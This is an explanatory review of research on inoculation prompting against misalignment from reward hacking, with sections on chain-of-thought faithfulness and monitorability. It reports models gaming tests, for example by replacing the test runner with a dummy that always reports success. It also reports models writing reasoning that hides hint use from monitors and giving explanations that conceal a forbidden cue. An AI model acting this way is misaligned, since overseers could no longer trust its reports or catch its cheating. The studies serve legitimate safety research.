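In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment by training an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with RL on 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would normally fail. The system prompt described two hacks: ending the program before any test runs, and recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Training used GRPO and lasted 24 updates.

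In some runs, the researchers added one of two inoculation prompts to the training prompt. An inoculation prompt requests or excuses the unwanted behaviour during training and is absent when the model is tested. One told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The other asked it to hack whenever it could and described hacking as helpful, aligned behaviour.

For other runs, they put the same message into the model before RL began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented articles and essays about a world where reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, and mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary text. This technique, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on made-up texts in the style of pretraining data until it behaves as though their contents were true. If it worked as inoculation, developers could protect a model against later training that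 they don't control.

In a control condition, the model trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Each condition had five RL runs starting from the original model and four starting from the document-trained one. The outcome was an average of ten scores for misbehaviour such as deceiving users, helping with harmful requests and acting against people out of self-interest.

Among runs from the original model, those that learned to hack ended with higher misalignment scores than those with repaired tests. Inoculated runs also hacked, but scored about the same as runs that never learned to hack. Runs that learned to hack from the document-trained model had the highest scores. Hackers from both starting models ended up hacking about 100% of the time, so the documents did not raise misalignment by raising the final hacking rate.

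Runs trained on the repaired tests are a better control than runs that happened not to learn the hack. The experimenters didn't determine which runs learned it, so whatever stopped some runs from hacking may also have affected their other behaviour. But repairing the tests is still a compound treatment, because besides making hacking useless, it may change how often the model earns a reward and therefore how far its weights move.

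### Nine runs and 126 ways to divide them

The four document-trained hacking runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five hacking runs from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test measures how surprising such a separation would be if the documents had made no difference. In that case, the nine scores would have been the same whichever runs carried the label "document-trained", and any four of the nine could have carried it. The number of ways to choose four runs from nine is

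9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

For each choice, the test computes the difference between the two group averages. The p-value is the share of choices whose difference is at least as large as the real one. Every document-trained run scored higher than every other run, so only the real grouping gives a difference that large in that direction, and the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

Jose and Stastny used a two-sided test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction. When groups are the same size, each choice of which scores get the label has a mirror image with the labels exchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is two divided by the number of choices, but this doesn't apply to groups of four and five. The most extreme choice in the opposite direction gives the label to the four lowest scores. It must produce a smaller difference than the real one here, because the reported two-sided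 p-value is still 0.008. The comparison with inoculated hackers gave the same value. When the researchers left out one of the ten scores, the two p-values rose to 0.016 and 0.024, equivalent to two and three choices out of 126.

The test doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores, but with few runs it can't give a small p-value. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every score in one group is higher than every score in the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.1.

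All four document-trained runs also began from the same document-trained model, so the test compares that one model with the original Llama. Training on the documents again with another seed might produce a model that responds differently to RL, and the p-value does not account for this.

### Separating the documents' effect from that of RL

Training on the documents had already changed the model before RL. In one scenario, about a planned system for detecting misaligned models, it raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny left this score out in their second set of tests. The averages below exclude it.

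| Starting model | Before RL | After learning to hack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Document-trained Llama | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

The two groups of hackers differ by 0.134. The documents account for 0.033 of this difference before RL, and the remaining 0.101 arose during RL. When the tests were repaired, RL raised the document-trained model's score only to 0.334, so most of the increase with the unrepaired tests depended on the model being able to exploit them.

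The evidence that learning to hack makes an ordinary model worse in other ways, and that a prompt can stop this, is weaker than the evidence that the documents failed. On this measure, learning to hack raised the original Llama's score by only 0.033. The paper's permutation tests all involve the document-trained hackers, and none compares plain hackers with models trained on repaired tests or with inoculated hackers.

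### Why thousands of answers can't replace more runs

Jose and Stastny's main chart has narrower error bars than this argument would suggest, because they calculated them from evaluation samples pooled across runs. An appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run and explains that the pooled version can understate the variation between runs. If a study has R runs and samples n independent answers from each, the standard error of its average satisfies

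SE² = s_run² / R + s_answer² / (R × n)

where s_run is the standard deviation of the true rate between runs and s_answer is the standard deviation of single answers within a run. Sampling more answers reduces only the second term.

Suppose that training produces misbehaviour in 30% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. Sampling 10,000 answers from one run estimates this average with a standard error of about 10 points, almost all of it from variation between runs. Sampling 100 answers from each of five runs reduces the standard error to about 4.9 points, using a twentieth as many answers in total.

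A spread of this size is realistic. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom took two copies of Olmo-7B that had been trained on documents about reward hacks and trained them further with different seeds. In a scenario where the model could frame a colleague, one copy did so 65% of the time and the other 39%.

### What an inoculation prompt changes

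Inoculation prompting began in SFT. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training likewise reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code.

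One prompt that reduced emergent misalignment told the model that the code it wrote often contained a subtle error. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not reduce it. Tan and colleagues suggest that describing the bad behaviour in the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

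*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation, based on four other SFT settings. Prompts that made the model misbehave more before fine-tuning tended to protect it better, although the correlation was noisy. A model that already hacks the tests when told to doesn't have to learn to do so.

In RL, the same reasoning suggests that an inoculated model might be less misaligned simply because training changed it less. If a prompt makes the model hack successfully in every answer, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no learning signal.

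The document-trained runs are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They also learned to hack early, nearly all within 10 to 15 updates, yet ended up more misaligned. A better check would be to measure how far each run's output probabilities had moved from those of its starting model, and then compare hacking runs with and without inoculation that had moved equally far.

Training can also reduce an unwanted behaviour without producing the wanted one. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, researchers fine-tuned models with 16 inoculation prompts meant to stop them agreeing with users' false answers. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time. They mostly refused, avoided a clear answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's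 wrong answer.

### Traits that attach to the training prompt

An inoculation prompt is present in training but absent in testing, so a model may learn to misbehave only when the prompt is there. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and point out that any fixed text could cause it, whatever its meaning. It would suppress good traits as well as bad ones.

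An irrelevant prompt can serve as a placebo here, much as random rewards do for a reward signal. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 40% of its test answers after training without a special prompt, 15% after training with a sentence about astronomy, and 5% after training with an inoculation prompt. The inoculation prompt lowers the rate by 35 percentage points, and the astronomy sentence lowers it by 25. The meaning of the inoculation prompt accounts for the remaining 10 points, as long as a model can associate a trait with either prompt equally easily.

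Riché and Warncke tried this in seven SFT setups taken from the two original papers. Irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", suppressed some traits strongly in one setup and moderately in four. In the Spanish and capitals setup, they didn't suppress the traits and even helped them generalise. Results in the remaining setup were inconclusive. The effect also varied between irrelevant prompts. With the insecure code, for example, only one of them significantly reduced emergent misalignment.

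The researchers also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings, thousands of them in the larger datasets, so that the model could not associate a trait with one exact wording. This often restored wanted traits that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but it usually restored unwanted ones too. Rewording eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment with the insecure code, and most of the reduction with the examples of reward hacking.

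That result could mean that the fixed prompt worked mainly because the bad behaviour became tied to its wording. It could also mean that varied wording makes it harder for the model to learn the link between the request and the behaviour, which real inoculation also requires. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect, that the size of this part depends on the setup, and that inoculation does something more when it works well. Each point in their charts comes from a single seed, so some of the differences between prompts may be due to random variation between runs.

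*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives stronger evidence that the meaning of the prompt matters. The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of them pretrained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that elicited the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present in testing. If conditionalization were the only mechanism, restoring the training prompt should have brought the behaviour back in full.

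The study also used equivalence testing, though not to compare inoculation with a placebo. A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. To show that a difference is small, researchers choose a margin, here 3 percentage points, and run two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is 3 points or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is −3 points or less. If they can reject both hypotheses, they conclude that the difference lies within the margin.

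By this standard, inoculation had the same effect on all three base models. With the strongest prompt this is almost inevitable, because the rates all started between 6.6% and 7.3% and fell nearly to zero, so they fell by similar amounts. The published confidence intervals for these rates use each answer as the unit of analysis, so they leave out variation between training runs.

Conditionalization, where a model's behaviour becomes tied to its training prompt, is less of a worry in Jose and Stastny's RL experiment than in many SFT studies. The models that learned to hack without inoculation also trained with a long system prompt describing the two hacks, and the inoculation prompts changed only its ending. The prompt therefore changed by a similar amount between training and testing for both groups. The misbehaviour could still have become tied to the inoculation sentences, and training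 with an irrelevant ending of the same length would show whether it had.

During RL, a model can learn to hack mainly when the prompt contains a particular instruction. *Countdown-Code (2026)* trained two Qwen models using RLVR with an instruction that pointed out the loophole, and they hacked nearly every time. When the instruction was removed, they almost stopped. A developer would welcome this outcome, but the experiment does not show what happened to the models' wider behaviour.

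### Misbehaviour that comes back

A model that misbehaves only under certain prompts can pass a test that doesn't include them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such prompts in models trained by SFT. They retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes, which had seemed harmless. Under an ordinary prompt, misalignment was close to zero. When the question included a note about preparing materials for a class, misalignment averaged 7.1% across seven seeds, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

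Inoculated models behaved similarly. Eight GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code did so under the same prompts, so the harmless prompts did not cause the misbehaviour by themselves.

Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can work as a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers. Most inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, nearly all answers named Hitler, and a substantial share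 still did when the prompt said never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied greatly by seed. Under an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some seeds produced no such answers and others up to 90%. These figures exclude one of the ten seeds, in which inoculation had failed.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting (2026)* reports that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour also produce internal states closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This would explain why an opposite instruction can also bring the behaviour back, since it shares most of its words and its subject with the original. The finding is a correlation, and changing the internal states directly would be a stronger test of whether they cause the behaviour to return.

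It is uncertain how far these results apply to RL, because most of the training answers in these SFT experiments came from another source, whereas in RL a model learns from answers it has produced under the training prompt. To get closer to RL, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had given under the inoculation prompt. Misalignment then disappeared under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, but was still about 12% under the exact prompt, compared with about 22% when the answers came from another model. Training on its own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment further but did not eliminate it.

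### RL experiments with little or no spread

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's RL results with open models. The models reliably learned to hack, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. To test inoculation, the researchers trained Olmo-7B with six different endings to the system prompt, including one that asked for hacking, one that forbade it and a neutral one, and found no clear benefit. In the two scenarios with the most misbehaviour, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates.

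This contradicts Jose and Stastny less than it seems to. Each prompt had only one run, so the effect of a prompt can't be separated from the effect of a seed. The runs also had a KL penalty, and later experiments by the same team suggested that misalignment is more likely without one. If hacking hardly leads to other misbehaviour, inoculation has little to prevent. A commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and fairly wide error bars make the result hard to interpret. Showing that inoculation has no useful effect would require an equivalence test across several runs per prompt.

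In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of coding tasks without describing the hacks beforehand. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated more on new tasks, mainly ones that resembled their training tasks. On tests of broader misalignment, they scored about the same as before RL.

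The same two models did become misaligned after SFT on bad examples, so something about the RL must explain the difference. The experiment differed from earlier ones in too many ways to show what it was. The hacks were more diverse, no prompts or documents described them, and the models and settings were different. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model may learn a collection of separate tricks instead of learning to see itself as a cheat. They also suggest that documents about reward hacking may prepare a model to connect the tricks with a malicious character, which would fit Jose and Stastny's results.

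Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling the model that hacking was evil and that it must never hack. If context matters, a model that hacks despite this instruction should become more misaligned. Rewards fell briefly and then recovered, and misalignment did not rise. But the researchers added the instruction partway through training, when the model already hacked often, so it had little left to learn about hacking under the instruction. The model also never mentioned the instruction in its reasoning.

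Published results may overstate how often learning to cheat on tests makes a model worse in other ways. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through RL had failed and gone unpublished. If so, successful experiments are overrepresented in the literature, even if each one has a low p-value.

### Professed beliefs and later training

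Before RL, the document-trained Llama seemed to have learned the belief in its documents. It expressed this belief far more often than the original Llama when Jose and Stastny asked it directly about reward hacking, when they gave it tasks where the belief mattered indirectly, and when they had another model argue against the belief. It also judged hacking answers from the RL runs more favourably, whether the researchers presented them as its own or as another model's. From these tests alone, one would have expected the documents to work like the inoculation prompt.

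Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate outcomes. A drug may lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, even though people with lower cholesterol have fewer of them. A change in the surrogate predicts a change in the real outcome only if the treatment works through the surrogate, or if both respond to the treatment in the same way. Here the surrogate is what the model writes about hacking, and the outcome is how it behaves after learning to hack. The documents shifted the model's writing in the intended direction but its behaviour in the opposite one.

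Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. Pretraining presumably teaches the model to link reward hacking with bad intentions, and 200 million tokens of invented documents may be too few to break that link. The documents may even have strengthened it by making the idea of reward hacking more prominent.

As a check, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. After learning to hack, this model gave clearly more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor RL alone had much effect. Training on documents can therefore influence what a model learns from later RL. The comparison doesn't prove that the age of the association explains the different results,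 because the two experiments also used different documents and measured different outcomes.

The model may also have learned a belief that didn't excuse what it did. In the example document that Jose and Stastny print, good AI systems find loopholes and report them to their developers. During RL, the model was rewarded for exploiting loopholes without having to report them. A model that fully accepted the document could still regard silent cheating as wrong. The favourable judgements of real hacking answers are evidence against this explanation, but a fairer test would use documents about the exact hacks in the training problems. Jose and Stastny mention this possibility, and note that their results come from one model, one set of problems and a fairly small amount of document training.

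*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* tested another form of early training. It taught a model an invented word before SFT on risky advice, then put that word in the SFT prompts. This partly reduced misalignment, though cues resembling those prompts brought some of it back. The word still served as a reminder during SFT, whereas Jose and Stastny wanted protection that would work without one.

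Doubts about document training also affect studies that use it as a measuring tool. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat a method from Apollo Research and OpenAI. The method trains a model on documents describing what its grader likes and what another authority likes, then tests which of the two the model tries to please. RLVR did not make Olmo 3 favour the grader. Olmo may not try to please its grader, but the same result could occur if the documents changed what the model wrote about the grader without affecting its choices. A positive control that tests whether the same documents change the choices of a model known to seek reward would help distinguish these explanations.

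## Whether RL makes a model's answer depend on its written reasoning

A developer who reads "let's cheat" in a model's reasoning, as in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, can catch the problem only if the text reflects how the model arrives at its answers. RLVR normally rewards only the final answer, so it may teach a model either to make better use of its written reasoning (its chain of thought) or to find the answer some other way and write reasoning that doesn't affect it.

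### Reasoning as a cause of the answer

Let Z be the instruction, X the written reasoning and Y the answer. If the reasoning produces the answer, the causal diagram is a chain, Z → X → Y, and the reasoning is a mediator. If the model settles on an answer before it writes anything, it may write reasoning to fit that answer. The instruction is then a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, and no arrow runs from X to Y. In a mixed case, the answer depends both on the reasoning and directly on the instruction.

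The reasoning and the answer may agree in all three cases, so reading them can't show which one applies. Researchers have to change one part and hold the other fixed. Let Y(z, x) be 1 if the model answers correctly when given instruction z and reasoning x, and 0 otherwise. With altered versions z′ and x′,

effect of the reasoning = E[Y(z, x) − Y(z, x′)]

direct effect of the instruction = E[Y(z, x) − Y(z′, x)]

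Both are easy to measure in a language model, because a researcher can replace the model's reasoning with any text and let the model continue from there.

### Replacing the reasoning

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) estimated these effects for ten models on mathematics and logic tasks. They replaced the reasoning with random reasoning, and added a hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They drew an arrow wherever a change lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.01). A model has to use the question to answer it, so the hint tests only whether something the model should ignore has a direct effect on the answer.

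On three-digit multiplication, for example, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 65.2% when it was given random reasoning steps. A wrong hint lowered accuracy only to 98.2%, which was not a statistically significant change. Fu and colleagues therefore classed the model as an ideal chain on this task. R1 also writes a long "thinking" passage before its visible steps. Replacing that passage hardly changed accuracy, but the researchers kept the visible steps it had helped produce, so the result doesn't show that the thinking was useless.

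Three of the models came from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B, trained mostly with RLVR, matched the ideal chain on five of six tasks. The instruction-tuned version and a distilled version, trained by SFT on R1's outputs, each matched the ideal chain on three. The models also differ in their training data and in how much they write, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL.

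Fu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves, using GRPO on mathematical word problems. The number of tasks that matched the ideal chain rose from one to four. The table shows how much each change lowered accuracy, as a percentage of the largest possible fall.

| Task | Random reasoning, before RL | Random reasoning, after RL | Wrong hint, before RL | Wrong hint, after RL |
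|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3 | 93.8 | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| Multiplication | 72.3 | 72.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 13.1 | 0 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9 | 39.2 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1 | 46.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3 | 27.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Average | 61.2 | 58.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

All three additional chains appeared because the hint had a weaker effect. The average effect of the reasoning fell slightly; excluding addition, it fell from about 60% to 52%. A model can therefore come closer to the ideal chain without its answers depending more on its reasoning.

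The classification also depends on sample size, so a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect. LogiQA became a chain after RL because the effect of the hint fell from 3.1% to 1.9% and was no longer significant. On FOLIO, a larger effect of 3.8% was not significant even before RL, probably because that test had only 204 questions, compared with 600 for LogiQA.

Preference optimisation had a different effect. The answers of a Mistral-7B model trained with SFT and DPO depended less on hints than those of a version trained with SFT alone (19.7% instead of 39.4%), but also slightly less on the written reasoning (30.1% instead of 32.4%). Fu and colleagues conclude that preference training may weaken genuine causal links along with spurious ones. The evidence that it weakens genuine links is thin. Their text puts the DPO model's dependence on its reasoning at 13.8%, but their results for the six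 tasks average 30.1%, which is only 2.3 percentage points below the SFT model.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, removed reasoning instead of replacing it. They cut the text off after each token and made the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens, and p_T its probability after all of them. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

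CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over all k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, here between "this answer" and "any other answer" at the two points. CIR is zero if the answer was as likely at the start of the reasoning as at the end.

CIR also depends on where in the text the model reaches its answer. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a single point, the divergence is 0.53 before the jump (using base-2 logarithms) and zero after it. CIR is then about 0.48 if the jump comes nine-tenths of the way through, 0.27 if it comes halfway, and 0.05 if it comes after the first tenth. A model that solves a problem in its first few lines and spends the rest checking would score close to zero, even though its answer depended on those lines. Comparing only the probability with no reasoning to the probability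 with all of it would avoid this problem.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can check. They used 20,000 examples per task and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. CIR fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 ended below 0.1. A second measure, sufficiency, fell in 17 tasks. It measures whether another model can follow the reasoning to the same answer with and without seeing the question. Smaller and larger Qwen models and a Llama model also ended with low CIR on many tasks.

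To test whether the reasoning had been needed, the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. The models trained to reason were on average 5 points less accurate than the models that answered directly on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. A model can therefore learn the first group of tasks without written reasoning. This result and the low CIR together suggest that the models trained to reason had also learned to do those tasks without relying on their written reasoning.

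### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Fu and colleagues conclude that RLVR strengthens genuine causal relationships, while Yu and colleagues conclude that it often doesn't. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Fu and colleagues count ideal chains, which depend on two causal arrows, while Yu and colleagues use CIR, which concerns only the arrow from reasoning to answer. The average strength of that arrow also did not rise in Fu and colleagues' GRPO experiment, which started from the same instruction-tuned model as Yu and colleagues' main experiment.

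The interventions also differ in what they measure. Random reasoning can mislead a model that never needed any reasoning. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with its own reasoning, 85% with none and 40% with random reasoning. Replacing the reasoning lowers accuracy by 50 points, which shows that wrong text can change the answer. But the model hardly needs the text, since removing it lowers accuracy by only 5 points.

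In competition mathematics, each measure moved in the opposite direction from its paper's main conclusion. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the effect of random reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 90% to 73%. RL may have taught the models to work through hard problems in writing and to recover better from nonsense, which would raise CIR and lower the effect of random reasoning.

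The tasks probably matter too. A model trained on 20,000 examples of one kind of puzzle has a good chance of learning to answer without relying on its written reasoning. Fu and colleagues trained on varied word problems and mostly tested other skills. Yu and colleagues found that CIR and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They suggest that hard problems make intermediate steps more useful.

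The starting checkpoint is another effect modifier. When Fu and colleagues applied GRPO to the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B, without instruction tuning, the average effect of random reasoning rose from 41% to 65%. Much of this came from addition, where it rose from 5% to 98%. During training, the number of ideal chains went from 0 to 1, back to 0 and finally to 2, so the result also depended on when they stopped training. Neither study repeated its main training runs with several seeds. In *Why2Speak*, the dependence of behaviour on reasoning differed in sign between three runs with the same accuracy reward, so some of the 19 falls in CIR may be due to chance.

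### When hints and errors affect the answer

RLVR can also make models more sensitive to hints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were usually reliable. As training went on, the models followed wrong hints much more often but rarely mentioned them in their reasoning. Following hints raised the reward in this experiment but not in Fu and colleagues' training. The same algorithm can therefore strengthen or weaken the direct arrow from instruction to answer, depending on which behaviour the training data reward.

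In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) compared released checkpoints within two model families. They began the model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They counted a response as faithful if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer and if the model never switched position without explaining why. The model's original response also had to be consistent. Adding RL after SFT lowered the share of faithful responses from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B.

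Most failures in this test came from inconsistency, not from a lack of causal influence. A model counts as unfaithful if it silently corrects the inserted error and gives the right answer. RL may have made such corrections more common, because it rewards correct answers, without changing how much the model uses its own reasoning when no error is inserted. The training stage before RL also mattered, since a version of MiMo that had RL without SFT scored 58.7%, almost the same as the pretrained model's 59.3%. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that process images and text. Another model judged their reasoning less consistent with their answers as RL continued.

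Reasoning can also reveal what influenced an answer without having produced that answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) measured how well a second model could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. This often improved in the first 300 steps of RLVR, especially with instruction-following data, and then levelled off or declined. Checkpoints that improved most tended to attend more to the prompt, and their answers attended less to the reasoning. But attention is only a rough guide to causal influence. In one of the two models trained, checkpoints that were easier to monitor usually also gave different answers when the researchers altered the conclusion of the reasoning.

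### Reasoning left over from earlier training

RL can preserve reasoning that has stopped affecting the answer. As with the goblins, a reasoning step becomes more common as long as outputs that contain it score higher on average than outputs that don't. Suppose that early in training a model adds numbers correctly 80% of the time when it writes down the carried digits and 40% of the time when it doesn't. This 40-point gap makes the step more common. Later the model learns to carry digits internally and is right 95% of the time either way. The reward then makes the step neither more nor less common, so the model may go on writing down the digits indefinitely. Such text is called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

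A small length penalty would make the gap negative and gradually remove useless steps. It would also train the model to compress useful steps, which could make them harder for people to follow.

Reasoning is left over only if a step affected the answer earlier in training, stopped affecting it, and stayed in the text. Low CIR alone doesn't show this, because the text may never have affected the answer. Some of the 19 tasks where CIR fell may fit, but on others the text also lost much of its content. On a task about transforming matrices, for example, Yu and colleagues found that the steps were often reduced to a vague plan. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

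If useful reasoning is too rare at the start for RL to reinforce, training on a few examples first should help. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where CIR had ended near zero. Before RL, they used SFT to train the model on a stronger model's reasoning, without the final answers. With 64 examples per task, CIR after RL was about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Final accuracy was also higher with the larger sets of examples.

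Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, with no clear loss of accuracy. But CIR is a less trustworthy measure once it is part of the reward, because a model could raise its score just by delaying its answer until the last line. Sufficiency also rose, which suggests that the text did become more informative.

### The same step under different edits

Testing a single step can also miss the answer's dependence on the reasoning as a whole, because reasoning often repeats itself. If two lines both state an intermediate result, deleting either one may have no effect, while deleting both changes the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting, replacing or paraphrasing one step rarely mattered, and attributes this to such redundancy.

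Editing the reasoning may also change how the model works. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on sums of three-digit numbers. The model's reasoning adds the second number in parts, so 111 + 435 becomes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, and so on. When the researchers changed a digit in one of these lines, the next result changed to match 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step, and 21.1% of the time for the second addition.

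In ordinary use, the model probably relies on that step much more than a simple text edit suggests. Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects the edit as an error and stops relying on the altered number. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, while it solved other, unedited problems. When they imposed these patterns on the edited problems, the result matched the altered number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other edited runs, it matched 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention does not by itself produce the increase.

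Text edits can also give a higher estimate than activation patching. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts to look up, such as which made-up name is linked to another. Changing a name in the written reasoning led to the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.9% when they patched in the activations for the new name and left the text unchanged.

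Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate the importance of reasoning, but their patches may be incomplete, since patching the original fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time. Wrong sums are also easier to detect than wrong links between invented names, which could explain why text edits gave the lower estimate in one study and the higher one in the other. It is therefore risky to compare models before and after RL with only one kind of edit. If RL makes a model better at spotting errors, its answers will seem to depend less on its reasoning, even if it uses unedited reasoning just as it did before.

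### Explanations that please a reward model

Unlike RLVR, preference training rewards the explanation as well as the answer. The reward model receives only text, so it can't check whether the explanation gives the real cause of the answer. Two identical responses get the same score even if the model being trained solved the problem in one case and copied the solution in the other.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. In the first, the model had to solve a mathematics problem. Its prompt included a "math book" containing the solution and an instruction not to use the book. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the book and lower scores to correct answers in which the model admitted using it. In the second task, the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a person's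 profession.

Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. The higher accuracy could come from more copying, or from a reward model that gives good solutions higher scores, so Ferreira and colleagues repeated each problem with the relevant solution replaced by an unrelated one. They called an explanation unfaithful if the model was right only when it had the relevant solution and the explanation didn't mention using it.

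They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of responses ranked by the reward model. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful, taking the majority answer from 16 samples as the answer to each question. The corrected versions differ in when they warn the reward model.

| Model | Math book | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| DPO, ordinary reward model | 39.0 | 26.0 |
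| DPO, warning if the answer changes | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| DPO, warning only if the cue explains the answer | 34.3 | 15.2 |

The correction gives the reward model evidence about what caused the answer. For each response, the researchers remove the forbidden cue from the prompt and generate another answer. If the two answers differ, they add a statement to the original response saying that the model used the cue. The stricter version adds the statement only if the original answer was correct (or stereotypical, in the pronoun task) and the new one was not. The reward model can then penalise use of the cue even if the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

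This lowered the rate of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO. The two exceptions were both on the mathematics task and used the model's single most likely response instead of a majority. Even in the table, the rate for the math book stayed above its level before DPO.

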